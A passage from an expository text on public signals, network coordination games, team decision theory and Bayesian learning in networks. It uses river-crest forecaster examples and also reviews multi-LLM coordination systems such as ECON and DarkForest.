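This is always positive and rises with d. With γ = 0.95 and a gauge error of 10 centimetres, each forecaster gains 5 points from the bulletin at d = 0, about 19 at d = 0.5 and about 124 at d = 0.95. When all agents have the same desire to coordinate, they benefit more from a public signal the stronger that desire is, even though their actions may end up further from the state.

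### Ann's loss and the group's gain

In Murayama's three-agent example, Ann puts a weight of 0.2 on Bob, and Bob and Carol put weights of 0.95 on each other. The centralities are 2.95 for Ann and 10.26 for Bob and Carol, so c(c − 2) is 84.68 for Bob and Carol. With γ at 0.95 and gauge errors of 10 centimetres, each unit in the bracket is worth 0.05 × 100, or 5 points.

| Agent | c_i² | Cost of neighbours' misses | Bracket | Change in payoff |
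|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 8.69 | 0.2 × 84.68 = 16.94 | −8.24 | −41 |
| Bob | 105.19 | 0.95 × 84.68 = 80.45 | +24.75 | +124 |
| Carol | 105.19 | 0.95 × 84.68 = 80.45 | +24.75 | +124 |
| Total | | | +41.25 | +206 |

Ann loses because the bulletin moves Bob's figure away from the crest, which is also why she would keep it to herself. The bulletin has this effect only because Bob and Carol both see it. If Carol saw an equally precise private signal instead, Ann would gain 8 points from the bulletin.

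With the other weights unchanged, the bulletin makes Ann worse off if her weight on matching Bob is between about 0.016 and 0.67. Below that range she cares almost only about the crest, and she learns more about it from the bulletin. Above it she cares mainly about matching Bob, and the bulletin makes him easier to predict. If her weight stays at 0.2, she loses only when Bob and Carol each put a weight of more than about 0.87 on matching the other. Murayama also shows that, whatever these weights are, Ann can lose only if γ exceeds about 0.81, meaning that private signals are more than 4.2 times as precise as the public one.

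### Why followers matter

Bob's and Carol's gains stay the same when more newcomers like Ann join, since neither of them wants to match a newcomer. Each newcomer adds another −8.24 to the total. With m newcomers, the sum of the brackets is

49.49 − 8.24m

With six newcomers, the gains and losses almost cancel, summing to +0.05. With seven, they sum to −8.20, and the bulletin increases the nine forecasters' combined loss by 41 points. Without it they would have lost 1,230 points, so the increase is about 3 per cent.

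For any network, Murayama adds up the individual changes and finds that public information lowers total welfare if and only if

Σ_i c_i[(1 − d_i^in)c_i + 2d_i^in] < 0

where d_i^in is agent i's in-degree. Centrality determines how strongly an agent reacts to the public signal, and in-degree determines how much others suffer from her reaction. An agent's term can be negative only if her in-degree is above 1 and her centrality is above 2d_i^in/(d_i^in − 1).

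In the group of three, Bob's in-degree is 0.95 + 0.2 = 1.15. His term would be negative if his centrality exceeded 15.3, but it is only 10.26. With seven newcomers, his in-degree rises to 2.35, and a centrality of 3.5 is enough to make his term negative. His term is then −93.8, Carol's is 24.7, and the newcomers' terms add up to 60.9, so the total is again −8.2.

If every pair of agents put equal weights on each other, each agent's in-degree equals its out-degree, which is below 1, so the total cannot fall. In Murayama's alternative version of the game, public information can harm the group only if agents differ both in how strongly they want to match and in whom they want to match.

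Murayama calls the harmful pattern a *core-periphery network*. Core agents strongly want to match one another, and peripheral agents want to match the core agents, who don't try to match them. With the weights in the example, public information lowers total welfare when peripheral agents outnumber core agents by slightly more than three to one, however large the core is. Adding links can therefore make a helpful signal harmful if they create a small, tightly connected core with many followers.

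Markets in which securities dealers trade directly with one another typically have dense cores of this kind. Supplier networks also have hubs, but these hubs have few links to one another, so they have less reason to rely heavily on public signals. Murayama argues that a regulator needs detailed data on the network before deciding what to disclose. The data would have to show how much the hubs want to match one another, which a regulator cannot infer from how many trading partners they have.

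### Starting a bulletin and improving one

The aggregate condition compares having a public signal with having none. A regulator more often has to decide whether to make an existing signal more precise. Writing S(γ) for the left side of the condition, the total change in welfare from the signal is (1 − γ)S(γ)/τ_x. A small increase in its precision lowers welfare if and only if

S(γ) < (1 − γ)S′(γ)

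where S′(γ) is the slope of S. Greater public precision raises 1 − γ, the weight that every agent would give the signal for accuracy alone, and this magnifies any harm. It also lowers γ, which reduces everyone's centrality, especially in the core. The harm shrinks if the fall in centrality is the stronger effect.

Murayama's formulas give these totals for Bob, Carol and seven newcomers.

| Bulletin's standard error (cm) | γ | Change in total payoff compared with no bulletin |
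|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.99 | −125 |
| 70 | 0.98 | −148 |
| 44 | 0.95 | −41 |
| 30 | 0.90 | +189 |

The losses are greatest when the bulletin is about a fiftieth as precise as a gauge. Making it more precise than that always helps, but it remains worse than no bulletin until it is about a sixteenth as precise as a gauge. Cutting its standard error from 70 to 44 centimetres, for example, would gain the nine forecasters 107 points but still leave them worse off than if it were not published.

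## Setting the weights for a group under one designer

With seven newcomers following Bob, the bulletin makes the nine forecasters worse off because each decides alone how much to rely on it. Suppose their employer instead gives each forecaster a rule in advance for turning a bulletin and a gauge reading into a figure. The employer still can't collect the gauge readings before the figures go out. Under the best rules, the bulletin can't make the group worse off, since the employer could always tell everyone to ignore it.

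### Radner's team problem

Economists call a group with one shared objective and different information a *team*. Roy Radner worked out the mathematics in 1962, and Ui (2008), in *Bayesian Potentials and Information Structures*, restates his results in terms of game theory, where a team is a Bayesian game in which every player has the same payoff. The problem is to choose a rule for each member, before anyone sees a signal, so as to maximize the expected payoff.

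Under the best set of rules, changing one member's rule alone never raises the expected payoff. Radner called any set of rules with this property *person-by-person maximal*. In a team, a set of rules has this property exactly when it is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

But a plan can pass the test without being the best one for the team. Suppose Ines and Tom run their business as a team and both know that θ is 0.5. Together they make 1 if both invest, lose 0.5 if only one does, and make nothing if neither does. Both staying out passes the test, because neither can help by investing alone, but the team would do better if both invested.

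Radner found conditions that rule out such traps. If the payoff is a smooth function of the actions and is concave, meaning it never curves upwards in any direction, then any rules that pass the test are the best possible, as long as expected payoffs stay finite. The effect of a small joint change is the sum of the effects of its parts, so if no member can gain from a small change alone, no combination of small changes helps. Concavity extends this to large changes. The investment game doesn't meet the conditions because a yes-or-no choice allows no small changes.

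If the payoff is also quadratic with fixed coefficients, and the state and signals are normally distributed, the best rules are unique and linear. In other cases they may be very hard to find. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* cites a proof by Tsitsiklis and Athans that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

A designer may also be able to choose what the members see. Jacques Crémer found that teams do better when members all have the same information than when they have independent information exactly when the members' actions are complements. Ui extends this to some two-player games in which the players' goals differ. Suppose crests average 400 centimetres with a standard deviation of 20, gauges have a standard error of 20, and r is one half. Under the best rules, Ines and Tom each have an expected penalty of 100 if they read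 the same gauge and 150 if they read separate ones.

### Games that work like teams

Players with different payoffs can have the same equilibria as a team with a shared objective. This happens when the game has a *potential*, a single function that changes by the same amount as a player's own payoff whenever she alone changes her action. The team's objective is then the potential.

For Ines and Tom, the potential is

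−(1 − r)(a_I − θ)² − (1 − r)(a_T − θ)² − r(a_I − a_T)²

If Ines changes her figure, only the first and last terms change, and their sum is her payoff. The sum of the two forecasters' payoffs looks almost the same, but it includes the mismatch twice because a mismatch lowers both payoffs. Ines and Tom behave like a team whose payoff includes it only once, so they coordinate too little. In the population game, Myatt and Wallace found the weight on each source by minimising a single quantity, which is the average potential with its sign reversed.

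In another of Ui's examples, n workers split the value of their output equally, and each bears the cost of her own effort. They behave like a team that values its output at only 1/n of its worth.

More information never hurts a team that uses it optimally. In a game with a potential, this guarantees only that more information won't lower the best achievable value of the potential. It can still lower the players' payoffs, as it does in Morris and Shin's beauty contest.

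In Murayama's network game, a potential exists only if the two agents in every pair put equal weight on matching each other. Rescaling payoffs can sometimes correct for unequal weights, but not when only one of the two weights is zero. Bob puts no weight on matching Ann, so their game has no potential. Lambert and colleagues note this limitation of Ui's approach, and their matrix method avoids it.

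### Efficient weights in a network

The employer still faces a team problem, because the employer has a single objective: the forecasters' total payoff. Murayama solves this problem for any network. The terms of the total payoff that contain agent i's action are

−(1 − d_i)(a_i − θ)² − Σ_j (g_ij + g_ji)(a_i − a_j)²

The weight g_ji appears because agent j also loses when the two are apart. Setting the slope of the expected total to zero gives

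a_i = [(1 − d_i)/(1 + d_i^in)] E_i[θ] + Σ_j [(g_ij + g_ji)/(1 + d_i^in)] E_i[a_j]

This is an ordinary best reply, except that agent i acts as if her weight on agent j were

(g_ij + g_ji)/(1 + d_i^in)

The efficient rules are therefore the equilibrium of a fictitious game on a network with these weights. Each agent's weight on the public signal is again 1 − γ times her centrality, now calculated in the new network. The total payoff is concave, so if the state has a normal prior, Radner's theorem implies that no nonlinear rules would do better.

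The numerator makes agents take account of their followers. Bob doesn't care how far he is from Ann, but she does, so his rule should treat her wish to match him as his own. The denominator is the total weight of the payoff terms that his action affects, which is 1 for his own payoff plus his in-degree for everyone else's. Dividing by this total keeps the weights in proportion, so the more people follow Bob, the smaller the share of weight his rule gives Carol.

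In the three-agent example, nobody follows Ann, so her weight on Bob stays at 0.2. Bob's in-degree is 1.15, so his weight on Carol falls from 0.95 to 1.9/2.15, or 0.88, and he gains a weight of 0.09 on Ann. His centrality falls from 10.26 to 9.35, and his weight on the bulletin falls from about 0.51 to 0.47. If the bulletin gives 400 and the gauges all read 440, he publishes 421.3 instead of 419.5.

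The change brings Bob closer to the crest, even though his direct weight on the crest falls from 0.05 to 0.02. This happens because Ann stays near her gauge, and his rule now pulls him towards her. A widely followed agent should stay closer to the state if the followers mostly want to be right, as they do here.

Ann gains and the other two lose. With gauge errors of 10 centimetres, her expected penalty falls from 161 to 150, while Bob's rises from 71 to 75 and Carol's from 71 to 76. Bob and Carol would go back to their old rules if they were free to choose. The combined penalty falls by less than 1 per cent, from 304 to 301.

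Without Ann, the correction would go the other way, because Bob and Carol as a pair coordinate too little, like Ines and Tom. They should raise their weights on the bulletin from 0.51 to 0.67. With Ann in the group, Bob relies on the bulletin too much if her weight on him is between about 0.12 and 0.77. Below that range, her losses are too small to outweigh Carol's gains. Above it, she cares so much about matching Bob that she also benefits when he relies on the bulletin.

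Efficient rules matter much more when there are seven newcomers. Bob should put a combined weight of 0.42 on matching them and only 0.57 on matching Carol, which reduces his weight on the bulletin to 0.23. The nine forecasters' combined penalty is 1,230 without a bulletin, 1,271 when they see it and choose their own rules, and 1,038 when they see it and follow the efficient rules.

Even with the best rules, the group does much worse than it would by sharing information. If Ann, Bob and Carol could pool their readings before publishing, all three would publish the same best estimate, and their combined penalty would be about 29 instead of 301.

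### What the designer has to know

To write these rules, the employer needs to know γ and every weight in the network, but doesn't need to see any gauge reading. The table shows what happens to Ann, Bob and Carol when the employer gets γ or a weight wrong. The bulletin's true standard error is 44 centimetres (γ = 0.95).

| Rules | Ann's weight on bulletin | Bob's | Carol's | Combined penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
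| Everyone ignores the bulletin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 510 |
| Forecasters choose their own | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 304 |
| Efficient | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 301 |
| Employer thinks the bulletin's error is 30 cm (γ = 0.90) | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 337 |
| Employer thinks the bulletin's error is 70 cm (γ = 0.98) | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 346 |
| Employer overlooks Ann's wish to match Bob | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 371 |

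Each mistake does far more harm than perfect rules would do good. Overlooking Ann's link does the most damage, although it is the weakest link in the network. The employer then treats Bob and Carol as an isolated pair and has them rely more on the bulletin when they should rely on it less. In a team this small, an employer who is unsure of the weights would do better to leave the forecasters alone.

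The case for letting them choose their own rules is weaker if they make the same mistakes as the employer. If they also took the bulletin's error to be 30 centimetres, their rules would give a combined penalty of 349, which is worse than the employer's 337.

The efficient weights do not depend on γ. The employer could therefore change the marking scheme instead of writing the rules. Bob's marks would depend mostly on his distance from Carol and a little on his distance from Ann, and he would choose his own rule. The forecasters would then choose the efficient rules if they knew γ, even if the employer did not. Angeletos and Pavan consider a similar planner, who controls the agents' incentives but cannot pass information between them. The employer would still need to know who wants to match whom, and Bob and Carol would have a reason to conceal how much they care about each other.

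### ECON and the search for an equilibrium

Two recent systems apply ideas from games of incomplete information to groups of language models. In both, a coordinating model receives the other models' answers before it gives a final answer, so the group pools some of its information.

In a debate, models read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. *From Debate to Equilibrium* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents ECON, an alternative that uses less computation. In the standard version, a coordinator sends three other models a short strategy and a format for the answer. The three models answer independently, and the coordinator combines their answers.

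Each of the three has a small *belief network* that uses its history to set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, and a penalty for repetition. Training leaves the language models unchanged. It adjusts each belief network when the network's predictions of future rewards prove wrong. Further networks combine the agents' internal states and steer the training towards settings that help the group. A "belief" in ECON is thus a list of numbers that training updates to reduce prediction errors, whereas Ines applies Bayes' rule to what Tom might have seen.

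The table compares ECON with three rounds of debate on three sets of mathematics problems, using Llama 3.1 70B. Tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write, and the cost depends largely on how many they use.

| Problems | Debate, correct | Debate, tokens per problem | ECON, correct | ECON, tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.3% | 1,392 | 92.7% | 1,132 |
| MATH | 71.6% | 2,155 | 81.5% | 1,630 |
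| GSM-Hard | 42.0% | 3,031 | 51.4% | 1,519 |

Across three models, ECON averaged 21.4 per cent fewer tokens than debate, though its belief networks need 100 to 200 training episodes per task. On TravelPlanner, a test of planning trips under constraints, GPT-4 Turbo's pass rate was 9.3 per cent with ECON and 3.7 per cent with debate. The paper's abstract reports an average gain of 11.2 per cent over other multi-model methods, but in the detailed results that figure is the margin over Tree of Thoughts, which searches through possible lines of reasoning. The margin over rStar, which the paper classes as a multi-model method, is 6.4 per cent.

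With one coordinator, adding agents beyond four barely improved accuracy and sometimes reduced it. Xie and colleagues then used three coordinators for nine agents, with a central model above the coordinators, which improved results by 18.1 per cent over the three-agent version.

Whether ECON reaches a Bayesian Nash equilibrium is less clear. Xie and colleagues prove that one exists under assumptions about the rewards, and argue that training converges to it. But they assume that each network predicts its rewards accurately once training settles, which training does not guarantee. Training stops when the coordinator's answer and the training errors have stabilised and the average reward is high enough. These criteria do not test whether an agent could get a higher reward by changing its settings while the others keep theirs. A direct test would be to fix the settings of two agents, try many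 temperatures and repetition penalties for the third, and see whether its reward rose. Even if ECON passed, the equilibrium would be in the agents' temperatures and repetition penalties, not in their answers.

Xie and colleagues report that performance improved by 14 per cent once the system reached equilibrium. Their evidence of equilibrium is that training has settled, so the improvement may simply be the effect of training. They also argue that ECON's cumulative shortfall from the best possible reward grows with the square root of the number of rounds, while debate's grows in proportion to the number of rounds. But the result for debate assumes that one model's gain is another's loss, which seems odd when the models are looking for the same correct answer.

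ECON has something like a trade-off between matching the state and matching the neighbours. In most of its configurations, an agent's reward starts with a weight of 0.4 on the similarity of its answer to the coordinator's final answer, 0.4 on a score for the task and 0.2 on its contribution to the group. Training can adjust these weights. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the vectors representing the two answers. For vectors of length one, this equals 1 minus half the squared distance between them, so the similarity term is close to the coordination term in the matching game. All the agents match one coordinator, whose answer in turn depends on theirs.

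The task score is a weaker counterpart of the adaptation motive, because the coordinator assesses it. If the coordinator misjudges a problem, both of the larger terms can reward agents for sharing its mistake. When Xie and colleagues rewarded only similarity to the coordinator, ECON solved 74.3 per cent of the MATH problems. Adding the task score raised this to 76.2 per cent, and adding the contribution score as well raised it to 81.5 per cent.

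### DarkForest and the weighing of answers

Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DarkForest*, also have several models answer independently. Their worry is that models in a debate may adopt a persuasive mistake, so that agreement stops being evidence. DarkForest groups identical answers and gives each group a score:

(reliability of this set of agents) × Σ (agent's reliability × discounts × (0.5 + stated confidence))

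The discounts apply to badly formatted answers and to agents that tend to make the same mistakes. The system estimates reliability beforehand from 50 to 114 problems with known answers. Each answer's share of the belief is its score divided by the total.

Suppose two agents with reliabilities of 0.6 give one answer and a third, with a reliability of 0.8, gives another. All three state a confidence of 0.5. If the pair's joint reliability is 0.7 and the third agent's reliability alone is 0.75, the pair's answer scores 0.84 and the third agent's scores 0.60, so the pair's answer gets 58 per cent of the belief. If one of the pair usually copies the other's mistakes and the system halves that agent's contribution, the pair's share falls to 51 per cent.

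A coordinator then sees a short summary of the answers and their support, normally without the agents' reasoning, and gives its own answer. If it conflicts with an answer with strong enough support, a fixed rule overrides the coordinator.

With models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, DarkForest solved 76.8 per cent of the MATH problems, compared with 71.8 per cent for a majority vote among the same agents. It had the best score on three of the seven measures and came within two percentage points of the best on the others. On MATH it used 4,700 tokens per problem, while a method that passes messages around a graph of agents used 13,800. The largest relative gain, 30.7 per cent, was on a test of financial questions, where the share of correct calculation programs rose from a low base of 8.67 per cent to 11.33 per cent.

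Most of the gain on MATH came from weighting agents by past reliability, which alone raised accuracy from 71.2 to 76.8 per cent. Removing the coordinator left accuracy at that level and more than halved the number of tokens. On a set of legal questions, the coordinator improved accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points.

Li and colleagues also tested giving the coordinator the agents' full responses instead of the short summary. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy was 36.67 per cent with the full responses and 40.00 per cent with the summary. Neither percentage is possible with all 198 questions in their evaluation set, so this comparison must have used a different sample. If the sample had 30 questions, the difference would be a single answer.

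Li and colleagues say that DarkForest uses Bayesian game theory as a guide to design, without specifying payoffs for every agent or solving for a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. Its stated objective combines wrong answers, the cost of tokens and the risk that one agent's mistakes will contaminate later decisions, but DarkForest does not solve for the exact optimum. The objective contains no reward for matching a neighbour, so the efficient network weights do not apply. In the river game's terms, r is zero, and the remaining problem is to estimate the state from several signals whose errors may be correlated.

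## Repeated play and learning from neighbours' actions

ECON and DarkForest pool information by sending every agent's answer to a coordinator. Agents without a coordinator can still pool some of what they know if they act more than once and watch one another. Suppose Ines and Tom each publish a figure for tomorrow's crest at six o'clock and another at seven. The bulletin gives 400 centimetres, Ines's gauge reads 440 and Tom's reads 460. At six they follow the equilibrium rule, so Ines publishes 413.3 and Tom publishes 420.

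Tom can now work out Ines's gauge reading from the figure she published, 413.3. He knows that she moved only a third of the way from the bulletin to her gauge, because she was also trying to match him, so her gauge must read 440. If he mistook 413.3 for her best estimate of the crest, he would put her gauge at 426.7. Ines works out Tom's reading from his 420 in the same way, and at seven both publish 433.3, the average of the bulletin and both gauges.

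Eksin, Molavi and colleagues (2013), in *Learning in Network Games with Incomplete Information*, note that when agents care about one another's actions, an action reflects more than the agent's information about the state. Observers have to allow for the motives behind it. This is harder in a network, where Tom's second figure may reflect neighbours whom Ines cannot see.

### A benchmark without the wish to match

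The problem is simpler if agents care only about accuracy, because each then publishes her best estimate. *Efficient Bayesian Learning in Social Networks with Gaussian Estimators* (Mossel, Olsman and Tamuz, 2010) studies agents who each start with one normally distributed reading, all equally precise. In every round, the agents show their estimates to their neighbours and update by Bayes' rule. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel had already shown that all the agents end up with the average of everyone's readings.

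Mossel and colleagues prove that this takes at most 2ND rounds, where N is the number of agents and D is the network's *diameter*, the largest number of steps between any two agents. If the network has no loops, it takes only D rounds, which is the fastest possible because information travels one step per round. Agents in such a network learn the average of the readings, but most pairs finish knowing little more about each other's readings than they did at the start.

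The calculations are manageable because every estimate is a weighted sum of the readings, with weights that depend only on the network. With other kinds of information, they can be much harder. *Bayesian Decision Making in Groups is Hard* (Hazła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2017) shows that working out what a Bayesian agent should believe after watching her neighbours is NP-hard in general, even if the neighbours reveal their full beliefs. It can be just as hard to tell whether she should be nearly sure of one state or of another.

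### The Quadratic Network Game filter

In *Bayesian Quadratic Network Game Filters*, Eksin, Molavi and colleagues (2013) reintroduce the motive to match others. Each agent wants her action to be close to both the state and the average action of the whole group, but she sees only her neighbours' actions. The Quadratic Network Game filter is a procedure each agent can run to find her equilibrium action in every round.

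An agent who runs the algorithm keeps estimates of the state, θ, and of every agent's private reading. At the start she knows only her own reading, x_i, so she uses it as her estimate of θ and of everyone else's reading.

She then finds the equilibrium weights for the round by writing each agent's action as a weighted sum of that agent's estimates of the readings and matching coefficients, as in the one-shot game. Each agent now has N weights, so she must solve N² equations together.

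After acting, the agent sees what her neighbours did and compares it with what she expected. She corrects her estimates in proportion to the surprise:

new estimate = old estimate + K × (observed actions − expected actions)

The *gain*, K, is larger when the neighbours' actions reveal more about the quantity the agent is estimating. Engineers use the same kind of correction to track aircraft from noisy radar.

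Before the next round she also has to work out how everyone else's estimates have changed. She can calculate how much weight each agent's estimates now put on each reading, but not the estimates' values, because those depend on readings she has not seen. The next round's equilibrium equations depend only on the weights.

### Three forecasters in a line

Suppose a third forecaster, Rosa, joins Ines and Tom, and there is no bulletin. Tom sees the figures that Ines and Rosa publish, while they see only his. The three gauges are equally precise. Ines's reads 440, Tom's 410 and Rosa's 395, for an average of 415. Each forecaster puts half the weight on matching the crest and a quarter on matching each of the others.

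In the first round they have no shared evidence, so all three publish their raw readings.

In the second round Tom knows all three readings. Ines knows hers and Tom's, and expects Rosa's to be 425, the average of the two. Let p be the weight that Ines puts on her own reading, with the rest on Tom's. Rosa's position mirrors hers, so Rosa uses the same p. Let s be the weight that Tom puts on each of the other two readings. Their best replies require

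s = 1/6 + p/4

p = 1/4 + 3s/8 + p/8

In the first equation, 1/6 is half the one-third weight on Ines's reading in Tom's best estimate, and p/4 comes from his wish to match her. In the second, 1/4 comes from Ines's own estimate of the crest, 3s/8 from what she expects Tom to publish, and p/8 from what she expects Rosa to publish. The solution is p = 2/5 and s = 4/15, so Tom puts a weight of 7/15 on his own reading.

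| | Ines | Tom | Rosa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge reading, published in round 1 | 440 | 410 | 395 |
| Best estimate after round 1 | 425 | 415 | 402.5 |
| Published in round 2 | 422 | 414 | 404 |
| Published in round 3 | 415 | 415 | 415 |

All three second-round figures are closer to 410 than the best estimates are. Everyone saw Tom publish 410 in the first round and knows that the others saw it too, so his private reading now plays the role that the bulletin did.

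Ines expected Tom to publish 422 in the second round, but he published 414. The only part of his figure she was unsure about was Rosa's reading, which he gives a weight of 4/15. Ines can therefore work out from the shortfall of 8 centimetres that Rosa's gauge reads 395, 30 less than she expected, even though she never sees Rosa's figures. She lowers her estimate of the crest by a third of 30, to 415, and in the third round all three publish the pooled average.

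If she had taken Tom's 414 as his best estimate, she would have put the crest at 414, only 1 centimetre off. The error is larger when forecasters care more about matching. At r = 0.9, Tom would publish about 411.5 in the second round, and the same misreading would put her estimate 3.5 centimetres off.

### What the filter needs and how well it works

To use the filter, each agent has to know the whole network, the precision of everyone's readings and everyone's payoffs, and assume that the others use the same filter. These requirements are hard for people to meet. Villagers surveyed by Breza and colleagues often could not say whether two households in their own village were linked. The filter suits robots better, because an engineer can give them all the same map of the network.

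The computation also grows quickly with the number of agents. With 50 agents and one unknown number, there are 2,500 equations per round, and each agent solves them for the entire network. Standard elimination takes time proportional to the cube of the number of equations, so doubling the group quadruples the equations and multiplies the work by about 64. But none of the weights depend on the readings, so the agents can compute them all before play begins.

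Eksin and colleagues tested the filter in two sets of simulations. In one, firms choose how much to produce without knowing demand, in networks shaped as a line of five firms, a star of five and a ring of ten. In the other, 50 mobile agents try to head for a distant target while keeping their formation. Each agent starts with a noisy reading of the right direction, sees only its neighbours' movements, and gives accuracy and matching equal weight. These simulations used two networks, with diameters of 4 and 5.

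In every case, all the agents settled on the action they would have chosen if they had pooled their readings, and they did so in about as many rounds as the network's diameter. A wish to match the whole group therefore did not noticeably slow learning. On the star network, only the central firm learned every reading, while the outer firms learned just the average, which was all they needed to choose that action.

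These simulations cover particular networks, but there is a reason to expect the pooled answer whenever the agents agree. Once everyone publishes the same figure and expects to keep doing so, nobody has to give up accuracy to match, so the figure must be each agent's best estimate. Mossel and colleagues show that an agent's best estimate gives her own reading a weight of at least 1/N. If N agents share one estimate whose weights add up to one, each reading must therefore have a weight of exactly 1/N.

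This argument requires normal errors, or at least estimates that are weighted sums. *Learning To Coordinate In A Beauty Contest Game* covers a wider class of information. In that setting, Bayesian agents in a connected network always end up taking the same action, but that action may not be the best one given their combined information. For example, suppose the state is 1 if two tossed coins match and 0 if they don't, and Ines sees one coin while Tom sees the other. Whatever they see, each thinks the probability of a match is one half. They both publish 0.5 in every round and learn nothing, although their two observations together determine the state.

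Success in the simulations also depends on each agent receiving only one signal, at the start. *Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks* (2021) describes a failure that can arise over a longer run, even among fully rational agents. If neighbours' actions become informative enough, an agent does best to follow them and ignore her own signals. Her actions then give others no new information, which limits how fast the group can learn in later periods.

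### When actions change what others learn

Agents in the filter are *myopic*, meaning that each picks the best action for the current round. A forward-looking agent would also consider what the others learn from her action. Eksin and colleagues note that she might accept a lower payoff now to gain information she can use later. Her neighbours would then have to allow for this when they interpret her action, she would have to anticipate that, and so on, with the same regress in every round.

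In *Forecasting and Manipulating the Forecasts of Others*, Babichenko (2026) studies this problem in games where actions also move the state. In the main example, two players push a randomly drifting quantity. One wants it near +1 and the other near −1, both prefer to exert less effort, and each sees only a noisy private signal of where it is. When the first player pushes, the change in the quantity also changes the second player's signal. The second player revises her estimate and pushes back, which changes what the first player sees. Robert Townsend called the resulting problem "forecasting the forecasts of others" in 1983. Thomas Sargent later showed that a finite list of variables may not be enough to summarise such beliefs, even with linear rules and normal errors.

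The three forecasters have already used the idea behind Babichenko's solution. In the second round, Ines needs to know what Rosa thinks the crest will be. She expects Rosa's gauge to read 425 and knows that Rosa will average that reading with Tom's 410, so she expects Rosa's estimate to be 417.5. Ines gets this by applying a known rule to her belief about Rosa's gauge, so she doesn't need to keep a separate record of her beliefs about Rosa's beliefs.

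Babichenko extends this to a continuous stream of random shocks. Each player keeps an estimate of all the past shocks to the state and to everyone's signals, which Babichenko calls the *noise state*. Babichenko compares this to poker, where a player could track her beliefs about the order of the shuffled deck, together with how each player's beliefs depend on that order, instead of tracking her beliefs about her opponents' hands, her beliefs about their beliefs, and so on.

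With linear dynamics, quadratic costs and normal errors, an equilibrium is a set of *response functions*, which describe how a shock at one time affects each player's action at any later time. These functions contain no randomness, so a computer can find them by starting from a guess and repeatedly correcting it. For the two-player example, Babichenko divided time into 40 points, and the calculation converged after 19 corrections.

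This description is finite only in a limited sense, because the noise state covers the entire history of shocks and becomes a list of numbers only when time is divided into steps. The description's advantage is that it keeps every level of beliefs about beliefs. Babichenko also proves that if the other players use such linear rules, a player's best reply is linear too, even when she may choose any rule with finite expected effort costs. Any solution of the equations is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the unrestricted game.

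A player's best action now includes an extra term, the *information wedge*, which is the value to her of changing what others believe. It disappears if her actions do not affect their signals. In the two-player example, both players gain if they pool their signals, but the gain is about ten times larger when they want opposite things than when they share a target. Babichenko attributes the difference to what the players lose by trying to manipulate each other's beliefs. By that measure, forecasters who all want the right answer lose much less by keeping their readings private than players with opposing aims do.

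Suppose two players have conflicting aims and a fixed amount of signal precision is divided between them. If one can push with less effort than the other, their combined losses are lowest when that player gets all the precision. Even the player left without a signal is better off, because the two waste less effort pushing against each other.

Guan, Shames and Summers (2026), in *Forward-Backward Dynamic Programming for LQG Dynamic Games with Partial and Asymmetric Information*, use a cruder method for games where one player's gain is the other's loss. They stop the regress at the first step by assuming that each player expects the other's estimate to equal her own. They call this their most restrictive assumption, and defend it partly with numerical evidence that low-order beliefs can approximate higher-order ones with limited error. The assumption would work poorly in the river example,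 because Ines would publish her best estimate and no longer give the bulletin extra weight.

### Simple rules in place of Bayesian ones

Many models of learning in networks replace Bayes' rule with a rule of thumb. In DeGroot's well-known model, agents repeatedly average their own latest estimate with their neighbours'. They don't need to know the structure of the network or reason about anyone's motives. On the three-person line, Ines, Tom and Rosa would settle on 414.3 instead of the pooled average of 415, because Tom's reading enters everyone's average and so gets a final weight of 3/7. Over many nights, their typical miss would be only 2 per cent larger than with the pooled average.

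The same rule does badly on a star network of 50 agents. The central agent's reading gets about a third of the total weight, and the typical error is about 2.5 times what it would be if the agents pooled their readings. The loss from using the simple rule therefore depends heavily on how unequal the agents' positions in the network are.

Agreement is also harder to reach when actions are yes-or-no, because agents cannot move towards it gradually. Rational agents may fail to coordinate even after learning the state. On the line studied by Rospuskova and colleagues, for example, they all choose the safe action if the possible loss is large enough. Wang, Akyol and Vasconcelos (2026), in *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality*, leave out learning about the state and study how well agents coordinate when they respond imperfectly to what they see.

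Their game is a *stag hunt*, in which a risky joint task pays only if enough others take part. An agent who joins earns 1 for each neighbour who also joins, minus the task's difficulty, θ, for each neighbour she has. An agent who stays out earns nothing. Everyone knows θ. At each step one randomly chosen agent looks at her neighbours' current actions and joins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−βu))

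where u is what she would earn by joining. The number β measures her *rationality*. At β = 0 she tosses a coin, and as β grows she almost always picks the better action. Suppose θ is 0.3 and three of her four neighbours have joined, so that u is 1.8. She joins with probability 0.86 at β = 1 and 0.995 at β = 3.

This game has a potential, and in the long run the probability of each pattern of actions is proportional to e raised to β times its potential. The potential is highest when everyone joins if θ is below ½, and when everyone stays out if θ is above ½. Very rational agents therefore spend nearly all their time in the pattern with the highest potential, whatever the network. For less rational agents, Wang and colleagues prove that the probability of this pattern rises with β and with every link added to the network.

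Wang and colleagues also give a level of rationality, β, that is always sufficient in networks where every agent has K neighbours. This level is inversely proportional to K, which they interpret as connections making up for limited rationality. For 14 agents and θ = 0.3, their formula guarantees that everyone joins at least 90 per cent of the time if β is about 12.2 with two neighbours each, 4.1 with six, or 1.9 if everyone is linked to everyone else.

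Part of this effect arises because an agent's payoff is summed over her neighbours. An agent with twice as many neighbours has twice as much at stake in each decision, and the rule depends only on β times the stakes. If agents earned the average over their neighbours instead, the sufficient level of β would be the same for every K. Whether extra links help a real team therefore depends on whether they raise the stakes of each member's choice for her.

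Wang and colleagues next ask how to arrange a fixed number of links. If β is small, in the best network all agents have the same number of neighbours, or as close to it as possible. In their simulations with 14 agents and 42 links, the even network did better than randomly generated uneven ones. For moderate β, they prove only that an even network maximises a lower bound on the probability of coordination, and they leave open whether it is always best.

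The paper states the same result for very large networks at any β, but that proof looks less secure. It uses a bell-curve approximation to the potential, which is accurate for typical patterns of actions, but the sum to be estimated can depend mostly on very untypical ones, in which nearly everyone acts alike.

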